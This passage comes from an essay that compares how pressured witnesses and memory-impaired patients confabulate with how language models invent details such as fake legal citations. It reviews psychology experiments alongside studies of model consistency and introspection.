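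The students didn't remember any better in the second round. Only 1.1% of their answers changed, so nearly all the gain in accuracy came from leaving out answers they doubted, some of which were right. The students who faced the tenfold penalty on the written test happened to know slightly more to begin with, so the table understates how much that penalty reduced the number of right answers. After adjustment for this difference, and with both kinds of test combined, the harsher penalty raised accuracy from 81.4% to 88.7% and lowered the share of questions answered correctly from 44.6% to 39.1%.

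A simplified case shows why the last few points of accuracy tend to be expensive. Suppose a person's estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are right on average, so that 70% of the answers they rate at 0.7 are correct. With a threshold of $t$,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1+t}{2}, \qquad \text{share of questions answered correctly} = \frac{1-t^2}{2}$$

At a threshold of 0.5, accuracy is 75% and the person answers 37.5% of the questions correctly. At 0.9, accuracy rises to 95%, but the person answers only 9.5% of the questions correctly because they withhold many correct answers along with the wrong ones.

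The first pair of numbers is close to what the students achieved with written answers and an equal penalty, where their estimated threshold was 0.50. With the tenfold penalty, they answered 38.5% of the questions correctly, much better than the 18% or so that this simplified case predicts for their threshold of 0.80. This is probably because their confidence wasn't spread evenly. More than half of their ratings for written answers were either 0% or 100%, and a person who is certain that an answer is right or wrong, and is usually correct about that, gives up few correct answers by raising the threshold.

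Students based the decision almost entirely on confidence. The answers they gave in the second round had an average confidence of 89%, compared with 29% for the ones they held back, and a single confidence threshold for each student accounted for 92% of the choices. Confidence predicted whether they would give an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. They relied on it somewhat more than was justified, presumably because they had no better way to judge their answers.

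### When confidence misleads

In a second experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith gave 30 students three kinds of written questions. Some were ordinary. Others were "deceptive", meaning they tend to bring a wrong answer to mind, such as Sydney for the capital of Australia. The rest were so hard that they seldom brought any answer to mind. The researchers mixed these very hard questions with ordinary ones to make a set on which students knew about as little as they did on the deceptive set.

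| Questions | Right when students had to answer | Given answers that were right when they could skip | All questions answered correctly when they could skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.9% | 75.0% | 22.3% |
| Ordinary and very hard, mixed | 11.2% | 63.0% | 8.6% |
| Deceptive | 11.8% | 21.0% | 7.6% |

The last two rows show that the option to say nothing helps only people who can tell when they don't know. The students knew equally little in both, but with the mixed set they mostly recognized this and kept quiet. On the deceptive questions they kept answering. They were 67% confident, on average, in the answers they volunteered, and four out of five of those answers were wrong.

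These tests measured general knowledge, whereas a witness reports an event they saw once. People may also recognize their ignorance in fewer areas than the results suggest. Letting people put uncertain items in a "don't know" category has made their answers more consistent over time for facts, but not for conceptual knowledge or knowledge about themselves. Witnesses can also be confident but wrong. Koriat and Goldsmith cite work in which people given false information after an event confidently reported three perpetrators when there had been two.

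### Giving a vaguer answer

A witness who isn't sure that an accident happened at 5:17 can say "between 5:00 and 5:30" or "late afternoon" instead. Psychologists call the level of detail in an answer its grain size. *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer, 2002) describes an experiment by Ronald Fisher in which people recalled a filmed robbery either soon after seeing it or 40 days later. The later reports contained as many statements and were just as accurate, at about 90%. People kept their accuracy up by giving coarser answers.

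This works because people often remember the gist of an event after they have lost the details, as Goldsmith, Koriat and Pansky (2005) note in *Strategic regulation of grain size in memory reporting over time*. But a coarse answer, such as "between noon and midnight," can be very likely to be true and still be useless to the police.

Goldsmith and colleagues asked students for numbers and dates, such as the year Boris Becker last won Wimbledon, and had them answer each question once with a narrow range and once with a wide one. The students then picked the answer they would give as an expert witness before a government committee. Across three experiments, they chose the narrow answer about 55% of the time. They mostly chose the wide one when they had little confidence in the narrow one, and they were more willing to risk a narrow answer when the experimenters paid more for precision.

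About 90% of the choices were explained by a simple rule in which people give the precise answer whenever their confidence in it passes a threshold. A more elaborate rule, in which people pick the answer with the higher expected value, explained 76%.

Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008), in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, doubted that people who know almost nothing give absurdly wide answers, as the simple rule implies they should. Asked in conversation when Disney's *Snow White* came out, hardly anyone would say "sometime between 1880 and 1970", even if that is the narrowest range they are sure of. Ackerman and Goldsmith cite an earlier study in which people had to give ranges wide enough to be right 95% of the time. The ranges contained the true value only 47% of the time, and would have needed to be 17 times as wide to reach the target. Overconfidence probably explains part of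 this error, but its size suggests that people also dislike giving answers that sound silly.

Ackerman and Goldsmith therefore added a second requirement to the model, that an answer must be informative enough to be worth giving. Meeting both requirements takes decent knowledge. When people know too little, any answer they trust is too vague, and any answer that is precise enough is probably wrong. In the experiments, people in this position often gave the more precise answer despite their doubts, even though they could be as vague as they liked. They could avoid the conflict by answering "don't know" when that option was available.

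Even an ordinary question, asked calmly, can push a witness into giving a more precise answer than what they saw supports. "What color was the bag?" seems to call for a color, so a witness who saw only something dark over a man's shoulder has to either decline to answer or say "black".

### Pressing for more and trying again

Encouraging people to recall more on a single occasion adds few correct answers. Koriat and Goldsmith review experiments in which researchers told participants to be less inhibited, or made them produce more items than they would have offered. Participants reported more, but most of the additions were wrong. Some studies also found more correct answers, but the gains were small even under heavy pressure.

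Repeated attempts to remember something can recover real memories. In *Hypermnesia for Pictures*, Erdelyi and Becker (1974) showed people pictures and words, then had them recall as many as they could several times in a row. Without seeing the pictures again, people remembered more of them on later attempts, including some they had missed at first, but they didn't remember more of the words. They had to give a fixed number of answers each time, so they couldn't have raised their scores just by becoming more willing to guess.

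A new detail in a witness's second interview may therefore be a true memory that didn't surface the first time. But a second attempt also gives errors another chance to appear, and the witness can now draw on what they said last time as well as on the event itself. The picture experiments don't test that problem well, because nobody had suggested to the participants that they had seen a picture that wasn't there.

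### Where a remembered detail came from

A witness may clearly remember a knife and still be wrong about having seen it. They might have heard about it from another witness, or pictured it while answering a question. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out a framework for how people judge where a memory came from, and applies it to eyewitness testimony, among other things.

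On this account, people infer a memory's source from what the memory is like, because nothing in it directly records where it came from. According to the entry in Loterre, a database of scientific terms, they tend to attribute a memory to a real event if it contains more sights, sounds, feelings and details of time and place, and to imagination if it contains more traces of the thinking that produced it, such as the effort of working something out.

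The rule is sensible, but it can fail because a dull event may leave few details and a vivid daydream may leave many. It should be most likely to fail when a person has had to imagine something concretely and the memory of that effort has faded. An interviewer creates the first condition by making a witness describe something that never happened, and the memory of the effort then fades over the following weeks.

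### Making witnesses invent an answer

Maria Zaragoza and her colleagues at Kent State University designed experiments to test this. In a procedure called forced fabrication, participants must answer questions about things they never saw, guessing if necessary. The researchers usually call it "forced confabulation", but their participants are healthy adults who know, at least at first, that they are guessing.

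In *Interviewing Witnesses* (2001), Zaragoza, Payment and colleagues showed people a clip from *Looking for Miracles*, a Disney film about two brothers at a summer camp. An interviewer then questioned each viewer, mostly about things in the clip but sometimes about things that had not happened. In one scene a young man called Delaney falls off a chair and isn't hurt, and the interviewer asked where he was bleeding.

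Participants often replied that he wasn't bleeding, or that they hadn't seen it. The interviewer rejected these replies and told them to give their best guess, until they gave an answer such as "his knee". The interviewer then confirmed some of the invented answers, for instance by saying that "knee" was correct, and simply acknowledged the others before moving on.

A week later, a different experimenter told the participants that the interview had included questions about things that never happened, then tested what they remembered seeing in the film. Some participants now claimed to have seen what they had invented, and they did so more often and with more confidence if the interviewer had confirmed the invention. When the researchers asked for an account of the film one to two months after the interview, participants were also more likely to include confirmed inventions unprompted than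 unconfirmed ones.

The confirmation gave participants a reason to believe that Delaney had hurt his knee, since the interviewer seemed to know the film. But it gave them no reason to believe that they had seen him hurt it, which was the question on the later test. A source-monitoring explanation is that the confirmation may have made them less likely to remember that they had guessed. This is hard to separate from a simpler effect, in which people who think something happened assume they must have seen it.

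The later free accounts are stronger evidence than the recognition test after one week, because participants had to bring up the invented details themselves. In a recognition test, the experimenter brings up the detail, and a participant may say yes because it sounds familiar. Still, some participants might have included an answer in their free accounts because an authority had told them it was correct, without having any mental picture of it.

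Other experiments suggest limits to this effect. Pezdek, Sperry and Owens (2007), in another paper titled *Interviewing Witnesses*, showed people a crime video and asked 16 questions that it answered and six that it didn't. Half the participants could reply "don't know" and half had to guess. A week later, all of them answered the same questions again, and all could reply "don't know". Participants were less likely to repeat answers they had been forced to invent than guesses they had volunteered. But when they did repeat an answer to an unanswerable question, they were more confident in it than before, whether or not they had been forced to give it the first time.

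Pezdek, Lam and Sperry (2009), in *Forced confabulation more strongly influences event memory if suggestions are other-generated*, compared false details that participants made up with ones that someone else supplied. As the title states, the details influenced memory more when someone else supplied them. The effort of making something up may leave a trace that helps people later recognize it as their own, as the source monitoring framework would predict.

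In the published experiments overall, forcing people to make up answers produces false memories, and the effect seems larger when an interviewer confirms the answer.

### A whole event that never happened

A scraped knee is a small addition to a scene that participants really saw. In *Inventing Stories*, Chrobak and Zaragoza (2008) tested whether people could come to remember an entire episode that they had been made to invent. Participants again watched a film, and then an interviewer asked about events that weren't in it as if they had happened. This time participants had to describe an extended event, with people, places and actions, rather than give a one-word answer.

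The participants resisted vehemently. This is what research on fast "don't know" answers and on withholding would predict, because a missing episode is much easier to notice than a missing detail. A viewer who watched the whole film can reason that they would remember such an episode. The interviewers kept insisting until the participants gave a story.

| Time since the interview | How researchers tested memory | Result |
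|---|---|---|
| 1 week | Recognition test that mentioned the events | Few false memories |
| 8 weeks | Participants' own free account of the film | Participants included their invented events nearly 50% of the time |

The delay seems to have reversed the outcome. After a week, most participants could still tell that they had made up the episode under pressure. After eight weeks, many apparently remembered the story but not how it came about. Their resistance shows clearly that they had known the truth when they spoke, but it didn't protect them.

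Two features of the design complicate this reading. The test after one week mentioned the invented events again, so it may have refreshed the story in the participants' minds even as they rejected it. The two tests also used different methods, so the change from "few" to "nearly half" can't be attributed to the passage of time alone. But people are normally more cautious in a free account, because they choose what to include, so the difference in method makes the second result more surprising.

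In *When Forced Fabrications Become Truth* (2013), Chrobak and Zaragoza found that people were more likely to develop a false memory of an invented event if it explained something they had really seen. If a film shows a character in trouble but leaves out the reason, a made-up reason completes the story. Bartlett's readers similarly turned a strange tale into one that made sense to them.

The experiments took place in a laboratory, with a film that had no bearing on the participants' lives and an interviewer they had no strong reason to defy. A real witness has more reason to be careful, but may also be questioned by a police officer for hours, instead of by a student for minutes. The experiments show that the effect exists and that strong initial resistance doesn't prevent it, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens in police stations.

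### Opinions on a law that doesn't exist

The participants in these experiments objected before they gave in, but surveys show that people also make things up without being pressured. In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), Bishop, Oldendick and colleagues had interviewers ask people in the Cincinnati area whether they agreed that the 1975 Public Affairs Act should be repealed. The act did not exist, but about a third of the respondents gave an opinion on it.

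Nobody pushed the respondents to give an opinion, but the question offered only two answers, agree and disagree. Most said they didn't know, though they had to think of that answer themselves. Far fewer gave an opinion when the interviewer first asked whether they had one, so the wording of the question accounts for much of the effect.

People who give an opinion also claim less than people who report a memory. Someone who distrusts the government may take "Public Affairs Act" to mean more government involvement in people's lives and answer on that basis. They should have noticed that they had never heard of the law, but they haven't said what is in it, and the researchers didn't ask them to.

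### Claiming to know invented names

People also claim to recognize things that don't exist. Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003), in *The Over-Claiming Technique*, gave people lists of names from history, science, the arts and other fields and asked how familiar they were with each one. One in five of the names was invented. This makes it possible to separate what a person knows from how readily they claim to know things. In a simple version of the scoring, let $H$ be the share of real names a person claims to know and $F$ the share of invented ones:

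$$\text{knowledge} = H - F, \qquad \text{tendency to claim} = \frac{H+F}{2}$$

Suppose a list has 120 real names and 30 invented ones. Someone who claims to know 80 of the real names and 3 of the invented ones scores 0.57 for knowledge and 0.38 for the tendency to claim. Someone who claims to know 104 real names and 15 invented ones scores only 0.37 for knowledge and 0.68 for the tendency to claim. Although the second person claims more of the real names, the first person's "yes" is much stronger evidence that a name is real.

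People who were more inclined to claim they knew the names also tended to show other signs of an inflated view of themselves. Wanting to impress the researchers doesn't seem to fully explain this, because the method still worked when participants knew in advance that some of the names were fake.

In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) looked for another cause. They asked people how much they knew about personal finance, then how well they knew a list of financial terms that included invented ones such as "pre-rated stocks" and "annualized credit". The more people thought they knew about finance, the more they claimed to know about the invented terms, even when the researchers controlled for actual knowledge. The link was specific to the subject, so people who considered themselves good at biology overclaimed in biology in particular. Warning people that some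 terms were invented didn't remove the link.

These results could simply reflect that some people rate themselves highly on everything connected with a subject. To test whether feeling like an expert causes overclaiming, the researchers gave some participants an easy geography quiz, which raised their opinion of their own knowledge. Those participants were then more likely to say they were familiar with American towns that don't exist.

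Feeling knowledgeable about a subject may create a feeling of knowing, much as a familiar question does. People who know a lot about finance often come across terms they only half remember, and they have seen the words in "annualized credit" many times. "I must have come across that" is usually a fair guess for them, but here it was wrong. Participants in these studies rated their knowledge of the terms instead of defining them, so the results don't show how many would have invented a definition if asked.

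## Patients who confabulate, and healthy people who explain choices they did not make

People can add detail to something false without realizing it is false. Some patients with memory disorders do this when a doctor asks about their lives, and healthy people do it when they give reasons for a choice they didn't make. But the patients' stories often draw on real memories, and many of these patients reply "I don't know" when asked about things that don't exist.

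### Provoked and spontaneous confabulation

In psychology, a person who confabulates reports a false memory without meaning to deceive. Moscovitch (1995), in *Confabulation*, calls this "honest lying". Confabulation is a classic sign of Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder caused by a lack of vitamin B1 that often accompanies alcoholism. It also occurs after head injuries, in dementia, and after an aneurysm bursts in the anterior communicating artery, a small vessel that links the blood supply of the two frontal lobes.

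Clinicians have long distinguished false answers to questions from false stories that patients volunteer. In 1987 Michael Kopelman named these provoked and spontaneous confabulation. In his view, provoked confabulation is a normal response to a faulty memory, while spontaneous confabulation appears when a patient with amnesia also has frontal lobe problems (summarized in Dalla Barba, Brazzarola and colleagues, *A longitudinal study of confabulation*, 2016). Healthy people can also confabulate when questioned, for example when they are pushed for details of a holiday they remember poorly (Schnider, *Spontaneous Confabulation and the Adaptation of Thought to Ongoing Reality*, 2003).

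Spontaneous confabulation may not simply be a more severe form of provoked confabulation. In *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996) studied 16 patients with severe amnesia. They classified six as spontaneous confabulators because these patients had at some point acted on their false beliefs. They measured provoked confabulation by counting the false words each patient produced when recalling a list. Two of the six produced a normal number of false words, while three of the highest counts came from patients who had never acted on a false belief.

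One of the six, a 58-year-old woman, produced no false words. But she walked out of a test session to watch her children, who she said were playing on the terrace, though they were already adults.

### Married for four months

H.W., a 61-year-old man described by Moscovitch, is the patient whose answers most resemble a model's elaboration. He had a brain hemorrhage, and after surgery near the anterior communicating artery, large parts of both frontal lobes lost their blood supply. Scans showed no damage to the inner temporal lobes, which help store new memories.

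In a 1987 interview, H.W. said he had been married to his wife, Martha, for about four months, although they had been married for over 30 years. He then said they had four children, laughed, and added, "Not bad for 4 months!" The ages he gave for two of the children, 32 and 22, were roughly correct.

The interviewer asked how he had got these children in four months, and H.W. said that they were adopted. The interviewer then asked whether the couple had wanted to adopt such old children immediately after the wedding. H.W. replied that they had adopted two before the wedding and two since.

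H.W. agreed that this sounded "a little strange". But when the interviewer told him his records showed he had been married for over 30 years, he said this did not sound more reasonable and that he really believed it had been four months. He also said that both his parents, who had died years earlier, had been at the wedding.

The interviewer then asked whether he had really married for the first time at 61. H.W. now said this was his second marriage and the first had been two years ago, but he gave his age at the first wedding as 50. He said he had divorced his first wife. He also said he was Catholic, and when the interviewer pointed out that this would make a divorce difficult, he agreed and said the first marriage was invalid.

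Moscovitch calls H.W.'s answer of four months a primary confabulation, meaning it was honest but false. He thinks the rest, which he calls secondary confabulations, probably came from H.W.'s attempt to reconcile that answer with having four grown children. These secondary confabulations closely resemble elaboration, because H.W. needed the adoptions and the invalid first marriage only once his answer conflicted with other facts, and each addition let him maintain the original error.

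The interviewer's questions contributed to the false story, though. "What happened to your first wife?" implies that there was one, and the interviewer raised the idea of an earlier marriage before H.W. claimed one. H.W. also corrected himself at least once. When asked his age at the start, he said 40, then 42, then "pardon me, 62". According to Moscovitch, other patients readily drop a false story when someone tells them the truth.

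### Why H.W. didn't reject his own answer

Moscovitch's explanation starts from two ways of retrieving a memory. Sometimes a cue brings the memory to mind automatically, as when someone asks where Paris is. A question such as "When were you last in Paris?" usually takes a deliberate search, followed by a check that the result fits everything else the person knows. Moscovitch attributes both the search and the check to the frontal lobes.

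On this account, H.W.'s memory search returned a wrong answer and he failed to check it properly. A healthy person might also briefly think of "four months", but would reject it on remembering the four grown children. H.W. remembered the children and even saw the joke, but he kept the four months and changed his story about the children.

A wish to hide a poor memory could explain the adoptions, but Moscovitch points out that it doesn't explain why H.W. said four months in the first place. He also doubts that a confused sense of time is the underlying cause, because some patients describe events that never happened.

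Poor memory alone isn't enough to cause confabulation either. Moscovitch gave four confabulating patients words and asked them to describe a personal experience or historical event connected with each one. The patient who confabulated least in daily life couldn't produce anything. When the other three responded, they confabulated about half the time. Given the word "assassination", one described a shooting contest between David and Goliath, rifle against slingshot, in which Goliath died by accident. Patients with amnesia at least as severe, but no history of confabulation, invented far less, though the groups were tiny.

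In an informal test on another occasion, a patient correctly located familiar landmarks in Toronto and said he didn't know the unfamiliar ones. He confabulated about places he recognized but knew less well. This resembles a pattern in language models, the "dangerous middle zone" that *HalluHard* proposes for obscure names.

H.W. could also be firm about what he couldn't do. He insisted, correctly, that he could not repair a typewriter or a camera, despite prodding and strong suggestions. Moscovitch's explanation is that people don't need to search their memory to know whether they have a skill. This is plausible, but the theory is hard to test unless researchers decide in advance which questions require a search.

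Researchers also disagree about where the damage lies. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a 2018 review, links confabulation to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. But Dalla Barba and colleagues point out that it can occur after damage to any of more than twenty brain regions. Four of the 13 confabulating patients they studied did badly on a test of frontal functions, and none of the four confabulated more than the rest.

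### A filter for memories that no longer apply

Schnider's explanation concerns patients who act on their false beliefs. One was a dentist who repeatedly left the hospital because he thought patients were waiting at his clinic. Another, in a hospital in Bern, was convinced he was in Bordeaux. He admitted that the view from the window didn't look like Bordeaux, but added, "I am not crazy, I know that I am in Bordeaux!"

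According to Schnider, almost all such beliefs can be traced to real events in the patient's past. He proposes that the brain normally suppresses memories that come to mind but have nothing to do with the present. The orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, does this before the person is conscious of what the memory contains. If damage stops the suppression, an old memory feels current. Moscovitch's check comes after a memory has been retrieved and compares it with other knowledge. An earlier filter would explain why the man in Bern could see the evidence that he was not in Bordeaux and still not doubt that he was there.

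To test for such a filter, Schnider and colleagues showed patients a series of 120 pictures and asked them to point out any that had already appeared in it. An hour later, they showed the pictures again in a different order. The patients now had to ignore the first series and point out only repeats within the second. Every picture was familiar by then, so familiarity was no longer a useful guide. The score is

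$$\text{confusion} = \frac{F_2}{H_2} - \frac{F_1}{H_1}$$

where $H$ is the number of repeats a patient correctly points out in each series and $F$ is the number of false alarms. A patient with 36 correct answers and 3 false alarms the first time, and 30 and 15 the second time, would score 0.50 − 0.08 = 0.42.

All five spontaneous confabulators who took the test scored higher than every other patient and every healthy participant. Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues (2012), in *Forms of confabulation*, repeated the test with 29 patients. Those who acted on their confabulations averaged 0.52 and the others 0.18, though this time the two groups overlapped. Schnider also reports following eight patients for five years, and only those who stopped confabulating returned to normal scores on the second series.

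The filter is a better explanation for why a patient sets off for work than for why patients invent answers. In the 1996 study, the confusion score was unrelated to the number of false words that patients produced in the list test. The filter could account for H.W.'s first error, since his answer that he had been married for four months had been true decades earlier. But he seems to have made up the adoptions on the spot rather than mistaken an old memory for the present.

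### When the right answer is "I don't know"

If patients confabulate to fill gaps in memory, they should also answer questions about things that don't exist. Schnider and colleagues mixed 15 such questions with 15 about real things. The questions about invented things included "Who is Princess Lolita?", "Where is Premont?" and "What is a water-cove?"

| Group | People tested | Fake questions answered, average out of 15 | People who answered none |
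|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 12 | 0.8 | 6 |
| Spontaneous confabulators | 5 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Other patients with amnesia | 10 | 1.1 | 7 |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and Schnider and colleagues concluded that confabulating patients have no general tendency to fill gaps. But with only five spontaneous confabulators, the test could have missed a large difference. The published average, median and range imply that two of the five invented answers to seven and eight of the fake questions, while the other three answered one at most, much like healthy people.

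An earlier experiment by Mercer and colleagues (1977), which Schnider and colleagues describe, put more pressure on patients. The examiner asked very difficult questions, and in a second session repeated the ones that a patient had answered with "I don't know". The examiner falsely claimed to have forgotten to write down the patient's earlier answer. Patients who confabulated more did not answer more of these repeated questions. Like Schwartz's request for the *Varghese* opinion, the repeated questions relied on a false premise.

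Dalla Barba and colleagues used a longer test, the Confabulation Battery. Healthy people should answer "I don't know" to 30 of its 165 questions, such as what Marilyn Monroe's father did for a living or what they themselves did on March 13, 1985. The 13 patients, all severe confabulators, took the test twice, about a year apart. They confabulated on 22% of all questions the first time and 18% the second.

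The patients did relatively well only on the "I don't know" questions and on questions about basic personal facts, such as their age and address. Their success on the "I don't know" questions is weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems, because a patient who remembers nothing about 1985 gets the question about March 13 right without having to reject a false memory. Moscovitch likewise found that confabulating patients' most common error was to give no answer, or one with little detail, even when they could have found the answer by searching their memory better.

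Later results mostly agree. In Nahum and colleagues' study, 20 of 25 patients answered none of the fake questions, and confabulated answers to the battery's "I don't know" questions were too rare to analyze separately. One exception is patient C in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (2023), who had a raised confabulation score on "I don't know" questions about his own life.

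Nahum and colleagues nevertheless argue that gap-filling contributes to some false answers. Patients who answered more fake questions also confabulated more on the battery, with a correlation of 0.69. But the correlation depends heavily on one man, who had the highest score on both tests and said that soldiers had landed in his garden by helicopter to kill him because he was a spy. The scores published for the other 14 patients give a correlation of only about 0.30.

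### Where the false answers come from

Dalla Barba and colleagues also sorted the false answers by content. In the first session, 37% were habits or familiar events that the patient presented as a specific occasion. For example, a man who always went to work on Mondays might say he had gone last Monday, though he was in the hospital that day. Another 19% were real events with the wrong time or place, and 18% mixed up related events or family members. Only 18% were plausible memories with no recognizable source, and some of those may have had a source the researchers didn't know about.

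A year later, patients confabulated again on 44.7% of the same questions, and the content was consistent in 72.9% of those cases. They therefore repeated about a third of their original confabulations in much the same form (0.447 × 0.729 ≈ 0.33). Asking the same question twice exposes many of the references that models invent, but it would miss a good number of these confabulations.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

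Healthy people can also fluently explain something that didn't happen. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face. The experimenter then slid a photograph across the table and, on some trials, asked for the reasons behind the choice. On three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand over the face that the participant had rejected. The researchers call the failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

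Participants noticed only 46 of 354 switches (13%) at the time. Counting every switch they identified afterwards, they detected no more than 26%. The similarity of the two faces made no difference. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have noticed if someone had switched the photographs.

Raters found the reasons participants gave for switched faces just as specific, emotional and confident as the reasons they gave for real choices. Some participants mentioned features that only the switched face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blond woman, so they can't have been reporting the real reason. Others gave a reason that fit only the face they had originally chosen, such as praising a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman. These participants evidently still remembered something of their choice.

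The reasons for switched faces were as detailed as those for real choices, but both were short phrases, much less detailed than a page of legal analysis. They averaged 38 characters for switched faces and 33 for real choices, and many were too general to match to either face.

*Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) reports a similar effect with jams and teas instead of photographs. People chose between two jams or two teas, then sampled their choice again and explained it, unaware that the researchers had switched the contents of the containers. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

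These participants were explaining a preference rather than recalling an event, and they could see the face they were describing. Someone who says "she has nice eyes" may be giving an honest opinion of that face. Their mistake is believing that they chose it, and the experimenter gave them good reason to believe so. Johansson and colleagues think most participants would have spotted the switches immediately if asked to look for them.

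The photograph works somewhat like a wrong answer that researchers plant in a model's context, because the person takes it as their own choice and gives reasons for it. But the experimenters did not challenge each explanation as the interviewer challenged H.W., so we don't know whether participants would have invented more reasons to defend the choice or started to doubt they had made it.

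## Where a pressed model and a pressed person differ

When someone presses them for details they don't have, a witness and a language model may both invent something specific, make it fit what they have already said, and sound sure of it. They differ most in what they start with and what they keep afterwards. A witness remembers an event and will later remember the interview, whereas a model has what it learned in training and the text of the conversation, and usually keeps nothing once the conversation ends.

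Recent experiments have found some self-monitoring in models, and people's judgments of their own answers are sometimes no better than chance. This makes the common claim that people check their answers and models don't harder to defend.

The table compares a person with a model that has no search tool and no saved memories.

| | Person | Model | Type of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the question | Memories of an event, or of nothing like it | Tendencies from training, plus the conversation so far | Kind |
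| What the first invented answer becomes | A memory that at first includes having guessed | Text in the context that nothing marks as a guess | Mostly kind |
| Checks on the answer | Confidence, plausibility, a sense of where the detail came from | Partial internal signals that the reply often doesn't reflect | Degree |
| Cost of "I don't know" | Social pressure and the stakes of the moment | Mostly a result of training, though instructions can shift it | Training |
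| Same question in a fresh setting | The person remembers the first answer | The model starts again from the same tendencies | Kind |
| Afterwards | Sometimes a lasting false memory | Nothing | Kind, unless the product saves memories |

### What exists before the question

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares how a person and a model play twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes/no questions. A person who plays fairly picks an object, such as a kettle, and answers every question about it. A model told to think of an object without naming it doesn't commit to one. It gives answers that fit its earlier answers, and many objects may fit them all. If the user gives up and asks what the object was, the model names one that fits. If the user regenerates that reply, the model will sometimes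 name a different object that fits equally well, which couldn't happen if it had picked one at the start.

Schwartz's request for the *Varghese* opinion was like asking for the object at the end of the game. The case name, the court and the ruling were probably already in the context, and many different opinions would have fit those details.

Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models, which have had only pretraining. Chat training makes replies less varied. Asvin G. and Lindsey's *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that chat models, unlike base models, have mostly settled on a topic before the first token of their reply to an open-ended prompt. A chat model might therefore name a kettle every time because "kettle" is by far its most probable answer, so getting the same object repeatedly doesn't prove the model chose it before the game began.

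The missing object is easy to supply if the model can write it down in a note that the user can't see, as Shanahan and colleagues suggest. Many current models write hidden reasoning, but the chat software may delete it between turns, along with the object. A note that lasted between turns would fix the game but not *Varghese*, because there was no real opinion to write down.

Comparing models with witnesses can exaggerate this difference. A viewer who watched Delaney fall off his chair could remember that he wasn't hurt. But the people in Cincinnati who gave opinions on the 1975 Public Affairs Act were in a position closer to a model's, because they had no event to remember, only general knowledge and the wording of the question.

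### Asking again in a fresh setting

If Avianca's lawyers had also asked ChatGPT for the text of *Varghese*, they would have read a different invented version from the one Schwartz read, according to *Mata v. Avianca*, a blog post by the consultancy Midwest Frontier AI. The post contrasts this with a vandalized Wikipedia page, which shows every visitor the same false text. Nobody ran the test in 2023, so this is a thought experiment, but it follows from how models produce text.

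The two versions would probably agree on some points. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a model gives answer $i$ in a new conversation. Two separate conversations then give the same answer with probability

$$\sum_i p_i^2$$

Suppose a model names the Eleventh Circuit as the court 90% of the time and picks the docket number from 1,000 equally likely ones. Two users who typed in the same citation would get the same court at least 81% of the time, but the same docket number only 0.1% of the time. They would probably also get a similar ruling but different facts.

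Shanahan and colleagues use the same test to separate invention from errors that a model has learned. If a model's training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, it should name France, the previous winner, as champion every time. If it is making up an answer, its answers should vary widely. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) defines confabulation as giving an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant factor such as the random seed can change it. For example, when asked what the drug sotorasib targets, a model may answer KRAS G12C, which is correct, on one run and KRAS G12D on another.

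This test works differently for a witness, who remembers the first interview and can repeat an invented injury to a new interviewer from memory. Even confabulating patients with poor memories sometimes give the same false answer a year later. A model in a new conversation can repeat an invention only if its training makes that answer likely again. Two conversations with one model are therefore more like interviews with two witnesses who have the same education and have never met than like two interviews with one witness.

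People may run a version of the repeat test in their heads, though. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) cites Koriat's theory that people feel more certain when the candidate answers that come to mind agree with one another. Researchers do something similar from outside a model when they sample several of its answers and measure how well those answers agree.

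### What the first answer becomes

Someone forced to invent an answer at first remembers having guessed. A model's context keeps no record that its earlier reply was a guess.

But a model doesn't treat its own earlier reply exactly like other text. Asvin G. and Lindsey had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts, then ran each model on all the answers and measured the entropy of its next-token probabilities. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's, meaning it concentrated its probability on fewer tokens. In further tests, the gap reached 0.1 to 0.4 (in natural logarithms) for models of about 70 billion parameters and was close to zero at about 2 billion. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed almost no gap, so the effect seems to come from chat training.

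This may have a simpler explanation than a model recognizing its own writing. The models' internal numbers track how unexpected the latest token was, and expected tokens lead to more concentrated probabilities for the next one. A model's own text consists mostly of tokens it had given high probability, including any fake citation it has just written. If the effect carries over to fake cases, which nobody has tested, it should make the model continue more confidently instead of stopping.

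The finding also makes the planted-error experiments harder to interpret. The model did not write the false totals in Sinha and colleagues' study, and a model might respond somewhat differently to its own errors.

### Words placed in the model's mouth

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can tell which words in their replies they had meant to write. Each model read a sentence and had to give the first word that came to mind. Lindsey replaced the answer with a random word, such as "bread", and asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The models typically replied that the word was an accident.

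The model could get this right by rereading the sentence and working out that "bread" was an unlikely response. It could also use the internal numbers it had computed before the answer, which contain information about what it was going to write.

To tell these apart, Lindsey ran the test again and added the pattern for "bread" to the model's internal numbers while it was reading the sentence, leaving the visible text the same. Claude Opus 4.1 accepted the word as intentional more often, and sometimes invented a reason why the word had come to mind. Adding the pattern only after the answer had no similar effect, so the model must have been using something from before the answer, at least in part.

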